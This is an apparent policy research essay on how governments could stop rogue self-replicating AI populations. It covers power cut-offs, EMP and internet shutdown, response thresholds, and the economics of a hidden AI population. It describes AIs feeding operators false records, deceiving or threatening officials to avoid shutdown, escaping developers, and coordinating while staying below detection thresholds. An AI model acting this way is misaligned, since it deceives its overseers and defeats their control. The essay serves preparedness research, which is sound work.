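Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous AI in a known location. They imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a leading company's model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money from them as supposed consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the AI feeds it false records. The company that built the original model cannot control the adapted version.

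Colgan and colleagues chose a less extreme emergency, where the law would matter more, because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the AI's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the government's realistic option would be to go to court.

Cutting the power might not stop a rogue AI. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Officials would also have to find the right building, and far more buildings could run an AI than could train one. Most policy proposals cover who should decide to stop an AI but give too little detail on how to carry out that decision.

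This finding is about what authorities can lawfully do, so it matters much less when companies cooperate. OpenAI stopped its own test in July 2026 without a court order, and a data centre operator might well cut off a customer without one if the police showed that the customer was attacking hospitals. A president might also act first and let the courts decide later. The gap in legal authority is most serious when a company doubts the evidence or fears being sued by its customers.

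But the Brown scenario is easier for officials than a rogue population would be. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order. If a court took ten days to rule and the population doubled every three days, there would be about ten times as many copies by then. Many might be on household devices or gaming computers, which have no data centre operator to receive the order.

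Six steps may also offer less protection than they appear to, because one problem can defeat several of them at once. For example, copies of the AI in another country could survive the shutdown of the model, the original data centre and its electricity supply. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI might deceive or threaten the people who could order a shutdown. If each step had a 50% chance of stopping the AI, and the chances were independent, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. With shared problems like these, the true figure could be much higher.

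### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and specialised AI

RAND has also examined what the United States could do quickly and alone about a far more dangerous rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a system that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the government and the well-being of humanity.

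The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse, which produces a sudden high voltage in wires and circuits. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth, and the large computing sites that run AI may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions.

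The pulse could also destroy much of the electricity grid, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the pulse for a US first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but nobody has the authority to do it worldwide. It would require control of the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be easier to target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers store copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

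Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite connections would remain. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to organise the search. The outage would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services.

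Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work, though it is still highly speculative. One idea is to release "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up computing power before the rogue AI could take it. Another is a "hunter/killer AI" that would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Defenders could run this AI in whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find.

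But a hunter AI independent enough to beat a rogue AI might escape control itself. Vermeer treats an off switch for digital vermin as desirable but not essential, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. A government that released AI-based vermin without an off switch could also end up with a second rogue population.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, even if governments accept terrible damage. This judgement is about the most extreme cases. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and did not test what countries could do together if they had prepared.

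### Wanting to act and being able to

Officials may only need to phone a rogue AI's owner if the owner still has access to it. A government might be willing to black out whole regions to stop an AI that threatens humanity. Governments are least equipped for cases between these two, where an AI is closing hospitals or stealing large sums and they have no precise tool that is both lawful and likely to stop it. RAND's participants thought that the United States had neither a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down nor the means to carry one out.

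Whether a government tries to stop a rogue AI could depend on whether officials know what would work. Officials who expect a campaign to fail might leave the AI to routine policing. Others might choose a drastic measure because it is the only one available. In both cases, the response would be weak evidence of how seriously they took the threat.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preparing organisations and coordinating their work, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a survey of proposed preparations. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to the Chinese government in place before a crisis, because they doubted they could arrange international cooperation quickly enough during one.

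Gruetzemacher's plan depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. If separate AI systems got out of control by accident, automatic circuit breakers could interrupt them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, governments would start by isolating individual systems, then cut off networks and computing power, and finally close power stations and factories. Officials could install the automatic breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. For the heavier measures, national security officials would need to agree in advance on who could authorise them.

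Even after a government stopped the AI's growth, Gruetzemacher warns, copies could lie dormant on scattered devices until the restrictions ended. The government would therefore have to eliminate the threat before reconnecting anything. It might have to maintain a shutdown for much longer than the public expected, and Gruetzemacher notes that losing electricity could endanger people who depend on life-support equipment.

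That is why Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make food, medicine and power supplies better able to withstand a shutdown. Officials are more likely to order one if they know that the harm will be manageable. It would be easier to cut internet access, for example, if hospitals could treat patients for a month without it. Gruetzemacher considers such investment politically easier than slowing AI development, but it could still take years, as it did to bring every American pipeline up to basic security standards after the Colonial attack.

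## Which steps toward power would cross the threshold

Governments would probably rely on routine policing while a population of rogue AIs earned money, committed fraud or bought computers, as long as officials mistook the AIs for human businesses or gangs. A visible attack that killed many people would almost certainly bring a decisive response, whoever was responsible. For several steps in between, the response would depend largely on whether officials knew they were dealing with an AI.

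The table lists the steps in rough order of salience. Its judgements are inferences from how governments have treated people who did similar things. Each is about whether the United States or a close ally, having discovered the act, would mount at least a targeted campaign against the culprit within a year. "Likely" means a chance above about two-thirds, and "unlikely" means one below about one-third.

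| Step | Closest human precedent | Decisive response if officials blame people (inference) | Decisive response if officials know it was a rogue AI (inference) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money lawfully | Businesses with hidden owners | Unlikely | Uncertain | Medium |
| Fraud | Background cybercrime | Unlikely | Uncertain | Medium |
| Stealing billions of dollars at once | The Binance theft of 2026 | Uncertain | Likely | Medium |
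| Acquiring a very large amount of computing power | Smuggling of AI chips to China | Unlikely | Likely | Medium |
| Stealing a leading AI model | Thefts of nuclear and AI technology | Uncertain | Likely | Low |
| Secretly paying or influencing politicians and voters | Russian interference in the 2016 American election | Uncertain | Uncertain | Low |
| Disrupting one hospital or city | The attacks on Monadnock hospital and St Paul | Unlikely | Uncertain | Medium |
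| Disrupting fuel, power or health care across a region | The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Ireland's health service | Uncertain | Likely | Medium |
| Killing many people in one visible attack | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Likely | Likely | High |
| Seeking control of military systems or mass-casualty weapons | A Japanese cult's nerve-gas programme in the 1990s | Likely, but perhaps too late | Likely | Medium |

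These steps are not ranked by how dangerous they are. Stealing a model could give a population of rogue AIs more lasting power than shutting down a hospital would, but it would frighten far fewer people.

### Earning, defrauding and stealing

Many people earn money through companies that hide their owners, and governments seldom investigate them, but they do investigate North Korea. It has placed thousands of computer workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and many of them did the work they were paid to do. In June 2025 American investigators searched 29 sites in 16 states that they suspected of supporting these workers. The next month a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping them.

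That scheme brought in about $17 million, far less than the losses from fraud. The United States pursued it largely because the money was going to a hostile government with a nuclear weapons programme. Officials may therefore act against honest-looking work if they fear whoever collects the wages, and they might fear a rogue AI. But sanctions already made it illegal to pay North Korea, whereas Scher knew of no law against a rogue AI that did nothing else wrong.

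Fraud usually brings only routine policing, though the campaign against scam compounds in Southeast Asia shows that accumulated losses can eventually provoke a stronger response. If investigators traced thousands of seemingly unrelated frauds to one rogue AI, they would have a single culprit and more reason to mount a campaign. A theft as large as the one from Binance would get their attention much sooner. Several American agencies responded to that theft within days, and they would have more reason to keep pursuing a thief that could use the money to run more copies of itself.

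### Acquiring computing power

The nearest precedent for buying computers on a large scale is the smuggling of AI chips to China in violation of American export controls. The owner of a technology company near Los Angeles faces three charges over servers containing such chips, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In December 2026, prosecutors expanded a larger, existing case by adding the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radar to an alleged conspiracy, according to Viviani (2026) in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*.

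$2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each, or roughly 67,000 GPUs. That may be enough to train a leading model, or to run more than 400 copies of the very large model in Wijk's example.

The American government takes chip smuggling seriously. The attorney general, the commerce secretary and the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division put their names to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). But the government's public response in both cases was to charge individuals with crimes, which is closer to ordinary policing than to a decisive response.

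Criminals who steal computing power have also mostly faced ordinary prosecutions. A Nebraska man who cheated two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, and used it to mine cryptocurrency, was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

Officials would probably respond more strongly if they learned that a rogue AI was using tens of thousands of GPUs. That many GPUs take up buildings and use a lot of electricity, so the government would have somewhere to send investigators. A raid on one data centre might be routine police work, but officials would then want to know where else the AI was running. They would probably need help from several agencies and cloud companies to find out.

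### Stealing models and other advanced technology

Governments have sometimes responded weakly to the theft of dangerous technology because the harm came years later. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he worked, and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Khan's network later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, and governments broke it up only in 2003 and 2004.

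The former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. An intelligence agency might make the same choice about a stolen AI model, hoping to learn where the copies were going. Such an effort could be serious without the public knowing about it. But watching a model that can copy itself is riskier than watching a human engineer, since there may be many more copies by the time the agency acts.

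Thefts from AI companies have so far mostly led to prosecutions. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Police arrested him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Governments have other options when they blame a state. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking American companies. The following year, while the United States was threatening sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, but they had someone to negotiate with. A rogue AI might not respond, and its other copies might not honor an agreement made by one of them.

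A government might now react more strongly to the theft of a leading model than it did to Ding's theft. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than as commercial software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states guard model weights and track AI chips much as they restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. If officials share this view, an AI that stole another AI would alarm them even before it used the stolen system. But there is no close precedent, so confidence in this judgement is low.

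### Paying and influencing people

Large sums can enter politics illegally without setting off a crackdown. According to American prosecutors, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political donations before the 2022 elections. Politicians in both parties benefited. The fraud came to light because FTX collapsed that November, not because anyone had questioned the source of the donations.

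Covert influence by a foreign government has brought stronger responses, though slowly. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election by spreading propaganda on social media and by stealing and leaking emails. President Barack Obama waited until December, after the vote, to impose sanctions and expel 35 Russian officials. Two years later, on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command responded decisively by blocking the internet access of the Russian company behind much of the propaganda.

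Romania acted much faster in December 2024. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated online campaign supporting the candidate who had come first. The annulment was drastic and politically damaging, but it cancelled the result of the campaign without stopping the people who ran it.

AI companies may be the first to notice when someone uses their models for influence campaigns. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic described real misuse of its Claude models, including for such campaigns, and published signs that defenders could look for. But a company can't monitor a rogue AI in this way when it runs on other people's computers.

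Discovering that an AI was responsible might do less to provoke a decisive response to covert influence than to the other quiet steps. Investigators could pursue the people who took the money, and prosecuting them might satisfy the public even if no one acted against the AI. Politicians who had benefited would have reason to play the matter down. The harm would also be less visible than a fuel shortage, since it is hard to show that a campaign changed any votes.

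### Disrupting services and killing people

Attacks on fuel, power or hospitals do not always bring a decisive response. The full campaign against REvil began only after three major attacks. A government might therefore respond to one regional outage with emergency measures and begin a serious hunt for the culprit only after a second outage.

In Axios' *The Big One*, several former American security officials said they worried most about cyberattacks on water and electricity. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because attackers would not want to use their best methods on everything at once. Others thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous.

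A rogue AI that caused a long regional blackout would probably face a decisive response sooner than a ransomware gang that did the same, because officials could not assume that the AI had done it for money or that it would not cause another. A gang might promise to choose its targets more carefully, as DarkSide did, and some officials might accept that they had little chance of arresting its members in Russia.

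The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States was at war in Afghanistan within a month. A government that could identify the culprit in a similar attack, and had some means of acting, would be very unlikely to leave the matter to routine policing. The cause of death would have to be clear, though, and in hospital cyberattacks it usually has not been.

Deaths that occur one at a time can reach a far higher total without provoking such a fast response. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 Americans in 2022 and again in 2023. The government prosecuted traffickers and imposed sanctions throughout, but it did not designate major drug cartels as terrorist organisations until February 2025. That September, the military began attacking boats it suspected of carrying drugs. The policy changed when it did because a new president wanted a harsher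 one, not because of any single mass poisoning.

### Reaching for weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how badly a government can misread the early signs of a weapons programme. In June 1994 its members released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Later that year investigators found chemical traces of the agent near one of the cult's compounds. They were still preparing a raid in March 1995 when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

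Two days later about 2,500 police officers searched the cult's buildings. The authorities arrested hundreds of members, and in 2018 Japan executed 13 of them, including the cult's leader. The response was decisive, but it came after two deadly attacks and did not end the organisation. A government commission declined to ban the group outright in 1997, and successor groups still exist.

Governments may now be more alert to this danger. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* finds that government AI institutes and leading developers treat AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber terrorism as a credible concern. Terrorists already use AI for other purposes. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that Boko Haram uses it in combat and daily operations. This is weak evidence about what would provoke a government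 response, because Nigeria had been fighting Boko Haram for many years before the group had such tools.

Responses to intrusions into military computers have depended a good deal on who officials thought was responsible. Gary McKinnon, a British man who said he was looking for evidence of UFOs, entered 97 American military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002. The United States charged him, but in 2012 Britain refused to extradite him. When malicious software reached classified military networks in 2008, American officials blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Pentagon banned portable drives for more than a year, and the incident helped persuade it to create Cyber Command.

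A rogue AI inside military networks would look much more like the second case. Even if it had only read files, officials would have to consider that it might be seeking weapons. They would probably respond decisively if they found it, but the search might take a long time.

### How an AI culprit could lower the threshold

Deleting copies of a rogue AI from rented servers would carry less risk of retaliation than attacking a foreign state's hackers, at least if the host country agreed. The AI would also have no citizens or allies to object, though it might have customers who would.

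Officials may also act sooner because the threat is unfamiliar. In November 1988 the student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that became the first worm to disrupt much of the internet. It reached only a few thousand computers, around a tenth of those then online. Within days the Pentagon's research agency had funded a new centre to coordinate responses to such incidents, whereas infections of that size no longer lead governments to create national institutions.

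AI agents were similarly novel in 2026. Australia's prime minister personally announced an intrusion that did little damage. In September, Khanna (2026) wrote that rogue AI agents had infiltrated the US Departments of Education and Commerce and the agency that regulates financial markets, and called for the House to return to deal with a "national security crisis". A member of Congress would probably not use those words about a human hacker who had done the same.

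The American government has also taken drastic action over an AI that had not attacked anyone. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The order came a day after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The shutdown lasted 18 days.

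This episode suggests some officials will accept serious drawbacks to deal with a possible danger from AI. But it may not be a good guide to how they would treat a different company's model, because the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Above all, the order worked because there was a company to obey it, and the same letter would have had no effect on a rogue AI.

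### How an AI culprit could raise the threshold

Police could not arrest a rogue AI or threaten it with prison. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled with how to communicate with an AI whose motives they did not know, and Smith and colleagues report that the participants wanted to better understand what such a system might want. A government can't easily deter an opponent without knowing what that opponent values, which leaves removal as the main option.

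A rogue AI's crimes may also look like ordinary ones. Suppose that a large theft by a human gang has a 40% chance of bringing a decisive response. If a rogue AI commits the same theft, the chance is 80% if officials know an AI did it. If they don't know, the chance is 30%, because the investigation stalls without a suspect. The AI is then more likely than the gang to face a decisive response only if the chance that officials recognise it is above 20%. If that chance is 10%, the AI's overall chance of facing a decisive response is 35%, slightly lower than the gang's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the ability to identify an AI matters so much for the quieter steps in the table.

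Many specialists already treat attacks by AI agents as a normal security problem. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that established security measures can largely control such attacks. In October 2026 three American agencies, including the NSA, responded to the year's incidents with ten voluntary practices for organisations (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). This advice is sensible for companies whose own agents misbehave, but it could also encourage officials to see the first truly uncontrolled AI as a routine matter for the victim's technical staff.

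Familiarity could have the same effect. CNAS's *Featured Reports* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed escapes by their agents in the summer of 2026. If such announcements continue every few months and little harm follows, the next one will attract less attention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it does, officials might never face a moment that clearly calls for a different response.

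Officials have not agreed in advance on where the threshold lies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty people played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for increasingly large cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A rogue AI would probably be harder to deal with, because officials would also be debating whether a rogue AI was involved.

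Knowing that the culprit is an AI probably lowers the threshold for a decisive response, especially for steps that officials would otherwise treat as business or ordinary crime. Knowing this matters much less after a massacre, which would bring a decisive response anyway. But an AI that officials fail to recognise gets no extra attention, and may get less than a human criminal would.

### A state that shelters or uses the AI

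A state might let copies of a rogue AI run in its data centres in return for money, stolen secrets or attacks on its enemies. If the state gained the power to direct the AI and switch it off, the AI would no longer be rogue, and its attacks would be the state's own. The arrangement would be more dangerous if the state could shut down the copies on its territory but had no control over the rest.

Russia has used criminal hackers in roughly this way. Alexsey Belan was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals when, according to American prosecutors, two Russian intelligence officers employed him to help break into Yahoo instead of arresting him. The hackers stole data on at least 500 million accounts in 2014. The United States charged Belan and the officers in 2017, but Russia did not hand them over.

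The consequences of sheltering an attacker depend heavily on what the attacker has done and how strong the host is. After the attacks of 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan because the Taliban would not give up al-Qaeda's leaders. It has responded to ransomware gangs in Russia with warnings, sanctions and some hacking. Those gangs had not killed thousands of Americans, and Russia has nuclear weapons. A strong country that sheltered a rogue AI could thus keep it below the threshold for military action, at least while the AI committed only theft.

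Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to be less patient with very powerful AI, and to sabotage threatening projects with anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. In their view, a state endangers every other state if it loses control of such a system, or if it keeps control and gains a decisive advantage. They are writing about national projects to build AI far more capable than people, so the argument applies less to a population of ordinary models stealing money. It also assumes that the AI is in a place worth attacking, but destroying one country's data centre could start a war and still leave copies running elsewhere.

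A state could also harbour a rogue AI without meaning to, and then hide it. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A government that had lost control of a hacking agent would have the same reason to keep quiet, and other countries might have no similar evidence for tracing the agent to its source.

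States are already giving AI agents this kind of work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the operations against about 30 targets. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, told Axios that a state that had broken into systems supplying food or water could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an agent. He also warned that the United States might not limit its response to cyberspace. Retaliation might be a fair punishment for the break-in, but it would not stop an agent that the state could no longer control, and it could end any chance of the two governments hunting for the agent together.

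Democracies could be slow to act for a different reason, their ties to the AI's developer. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT. Shamir and colleagues found that participants hesitated to act against the company because that meant admitting their own failure and harming a national asset. A government might hesitate in the same way if the rogue AI had escaped from its country's leading developer, and could lose days deciding whether to tell its allies.

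## Whether a rogue population could grow without provoking a crackdown

A rogue population could probably reach thousands of copies without provoking a decisive response, as long as officials mistook its work and thefts for those of people. Growing much larger would be harder, because the population would need far more money and every additional group of copies would have to avoid the kind of incident that alarms a government.

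### What the money would buy

If AI chips rent for $2 an hour each, a machine with eight chips costs about $140,000 a year (8 × $2 × 8,760 hours). A rogue population spending $200 million a year could rent about 1,400 of these machines, or 11,400 chips.

Large AI companies have far more chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million GPUs running by the end of the year. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. Both companies have probably expanded since, and chips differ in power, so a million is only a rough basis for comparison.

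| Yearly spending | Chips rented | Share of a million chips | A sum of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 570 | 0.06% | The ransom JBS paid in 2021 |
| $200 million | 11,400 | 1.1% | A quarter of the ransoms victims paid in 2025 |
| $2 billion | 114,000 | 11% | What North Korea's hackers stole in 2025 |
| $17.5 billion | 1,000,000 | 100% | Over four-fifths of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025 |

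If a rogue population stole $200 million a year in small amounts, the thefts could plausibly pass for ordinary crime. To match a leading company by theft, it would have to steal so much that banks and police could hardly miss it.

With 11,400 chips, the population could run 11,400 copies of a small model that needs one chip, or about 70 copies of the 160-chip model in Wijk's example. Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training a leading model, and 11,400 is just above the bottom of that range. But the population would have to stop most of its other activity to train one, and chips rented in small lots from many companies lack the fast connections that large training runs normally need.

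How quickly a rogue population could grow from one machine to 1,400 depends on its profits. If each machine earned 10% more than its rent every month, and the population spent all of that surplus on renting more machines, it would take more than six years. With a 50% surplus, it would take about 18 months. A population with a 10% surplus would shrink if cloud companies closed a tenth of its accounts each month, so ordinary enforcement might be enough to stop a barely profitable population from growing.

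### Ball's self-funding agents

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and worked on it at the White House in 2025, thinks self-funding agents are inevitable and expects them soon. Ball has met people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to release such agents. Ball doesn't think the agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this kind yet, because their model weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have switched the agents off.

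Ball thinks the only built-in limit on the number of copies is the cost of computing. Like a commenter in the 2024 debate, Ball expects competition to push the pay for honest online work down to roughly what the agents' computers cost. Crime can pay better, so Ball expects many agents to turn to it. They might search huge collections of public data for evidence of affairs and other secrets to profit from. Ball is unsure whether independent agents would stay rare because they earned too little, or become extremely numerous.

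Blackmail could stay hidden longer than fraud of the same value, because its victims have a strong reason not to report it. But if one prominent victim went public, others might follow, and officials could learn of thousands of cases at once.

Ball would give each AI agent a permanent identity rather than ban all agents without owners, because a ban would keep lawful agents out of the legitimate economy and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made parts of the drug trade worse. Agents without owners could trade lawfully, but by default they could not buy houses or operate bulldozers. Those that committed crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen.

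Under such a system, a population could become large with the government's knowledge and permission. But an AI running on hijacked household devices would not need to register, and Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system. The system might still help investigators, since large purchases by unregistered agents would stand out more once legitimate agents had identities.

### The restraint problem

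One reckless group could end the quiet growth of a population of any size. Suppose a population consists of *N* independent groups, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing an incident conspicuous enough to provoke a decisive response. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is about 10% for 100 groups, 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000.

The risk of an incident rises as the population grows. If a population started with 100 groups and doubled every year, it would have 1,600 in its fifth year. The chance of at least one incident over the five years would be about 95%, and more than half of the expected incidents would fall in the last year. To avoid incidents, the groups would have to become more careful as their number grew.

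The 0.1% is invented, but ransomware attacks give some idea of whether it is realistic. American critical infrastructure organisations reported about 93 attacks a month to the FBI in the second half of 2021, which would be about 1,100 in a full year. Three attacks that year, or roughly 0.3% of that number, led up to the campaign against REvil. Their targets were Colonial, JBS and Kaseya. A group that attacked critical infrastructure even once a year would therefore probably have more than a 0.1% chance of provoking a crackdown. The chance might be far lower for groups that committed only small frauds.

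Coordination would concentrate incidents in fewer years. A thousand independent groups would cause one incident a year on average. If all 1,000 instead followed a single plan with a 0.1% chance each year of going wrong everywhere at once, the average would be the same, but 999 years in 1,000 would pass without an incident and the remaining year would have 1,000. A quiet year is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the copies are coordinating.

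Coordination also requires communication, which investigators can find. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board around the time of the Hugging Face attack, according to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026).

Groups of rogue AIs that share a goal might restrain themselves without communicating. A group that cares only about itself has reason to risk a reckless theft, because it keeps the profit while the whole population may suffer the crackdown. Copies that all want the same outcome do not have that incentive. Franzen describes METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that risked their own test scores because the results might help the larger group. But copies of one model could also share its blind spots and all misjudge what would alarm people, as REvil may have done when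 it attacked a meat company.

Copying errors would make restraint harder to maintain. If 10 of the 1,000 groups changed in a way that raised each one's yearly chance of causing an incident from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one incident in a year would rise from 63% to 87%. Those ten groups would contribute slightly more of the risk than the other 990 together. A garbled instruction or a misleading note in an agent's memory could have this effect even if the model's weights were copied perfectly.

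An incident would not necessarily lead to a crackdown on the whole population. Governments have often broken up one ransomware gang while others carried on, and they might likewise break up only the group of AIs responsible. The other groups would be in much more danger if officials found that they were all running the same model.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker, a computer worm first detected in November 2008, is the best precedent for a very large population that did little. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and by guessing passwords, and infected millions of government, business and home computers in more than 190 countries. The criminals behind it could have used those computers to send spam or overwhelm websites, but they made little use of them.

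The encyclopedia article *Conficker worm* suggests that the worm's creators did not dare use it because of the attention it had drawn. David Harley, a researcher at the security company ESET, similarly wondered whether the gang had decided that the security industry was watching too closely, according to MajorGeeks' *Conficker Still Going Strong After Eight Years* (2016). Or they may have lost the means to use it, because a coalition of companies and researchers had taken over many of the web addresses from which infected computers fetched instructions. Police arrested four men, and one was sentenced to four years in prison.

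The coalition thought its biggest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers. More than five million still carried the worm at the start of 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected six years after defenders took control of the network, even though the attackers had abandoned it. Australia, Germany and Ireland had set up national programmes to help people clean their computers, but The Register (2015) reported that the researchers saw "no evidence for the impact" of such efforts.

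If both counts are comparable, people removed about 0.1% of the remaining infections per day between 2011 and 2015. To shrink a rogue population that doubled every seven days, they would need a daily removal rate more than 80 times as high.

Defenders could have done better, but few saw any urgency. Asghari and colleagues think some internet providers may have judged the disabled network too small a threat to be worth cleaning up. The neglected computers were still dangerous, though. According to The Register, about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, a program criminals used to steal from bank accounts.

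Conficker depended on people for instructions and improvements. Once defenders cut off the instructions, infected computers could keep spreading the worm but do little else. A rogue AI could keep making decisions and look for new flaws when owners repaired the old ones.

On the other hand, a language model needs much more computing power than Conficker did, so it could not have run on many of the computers that Conficker infected, and owners would have been more likely to notice it on the rest. Officials could also dismiss Conficker as idle because they understood roughly what it was, but they would find it much harder to ignore a million copies of an AI whose aims they did not know.

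### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

The Rogue Replication Timeline is Alvin Ånestrand's alternative to *AI 2027*, a better-known scenario about the development of superhuman AI. In the scenario, the first wave of rogue AIs starts in mid-2026, after a developer publishes a capable open-weight model. Some people release copies carelessly, and others do so deliberately and give them starting money. By November, about 100,000 copies are running. Around 70% earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% try to cause destruction.

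| Forecast for 2026 | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models can copy themselves and keep running | Models had completed the copying sequence in simplified tests |
| About 100,000 rogue AIs are running | Nobody had publicly identified one |
| Governments set up teams to hunt them | Governments held inquiries and proposed laws aimed mainly at AI companies |
| Rogue AIs gather in online communities | OpenAI's agents, which had an owner, exchanged messages on a German wiki and at least ten other sites |
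| Rogue AIs attack power grids and water systems, mostly without success | No publicly known case |
| Leading companies' own models speed up AI research only slightly | Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors |

The forecast underestimated how capable AI would become in 2026, but apparently predicted that it would escape sooner than it did. Greater ability alone has evidently not produced the wave of rogue AIs that Ånestrand imagined. One reason may be that the agents that broke out in 2026 were mostly trying to finish tasks rather than survive on their own. Another may be that few people have yet tried to release self-copying AIs. However, some rogue AIs could already be running if everyone who has dealt with them mistook them for people.

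*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a rogue AI population that reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-year. Its author explains in a comment that the population could not exceed a few million because models of roughly human ability are too large.

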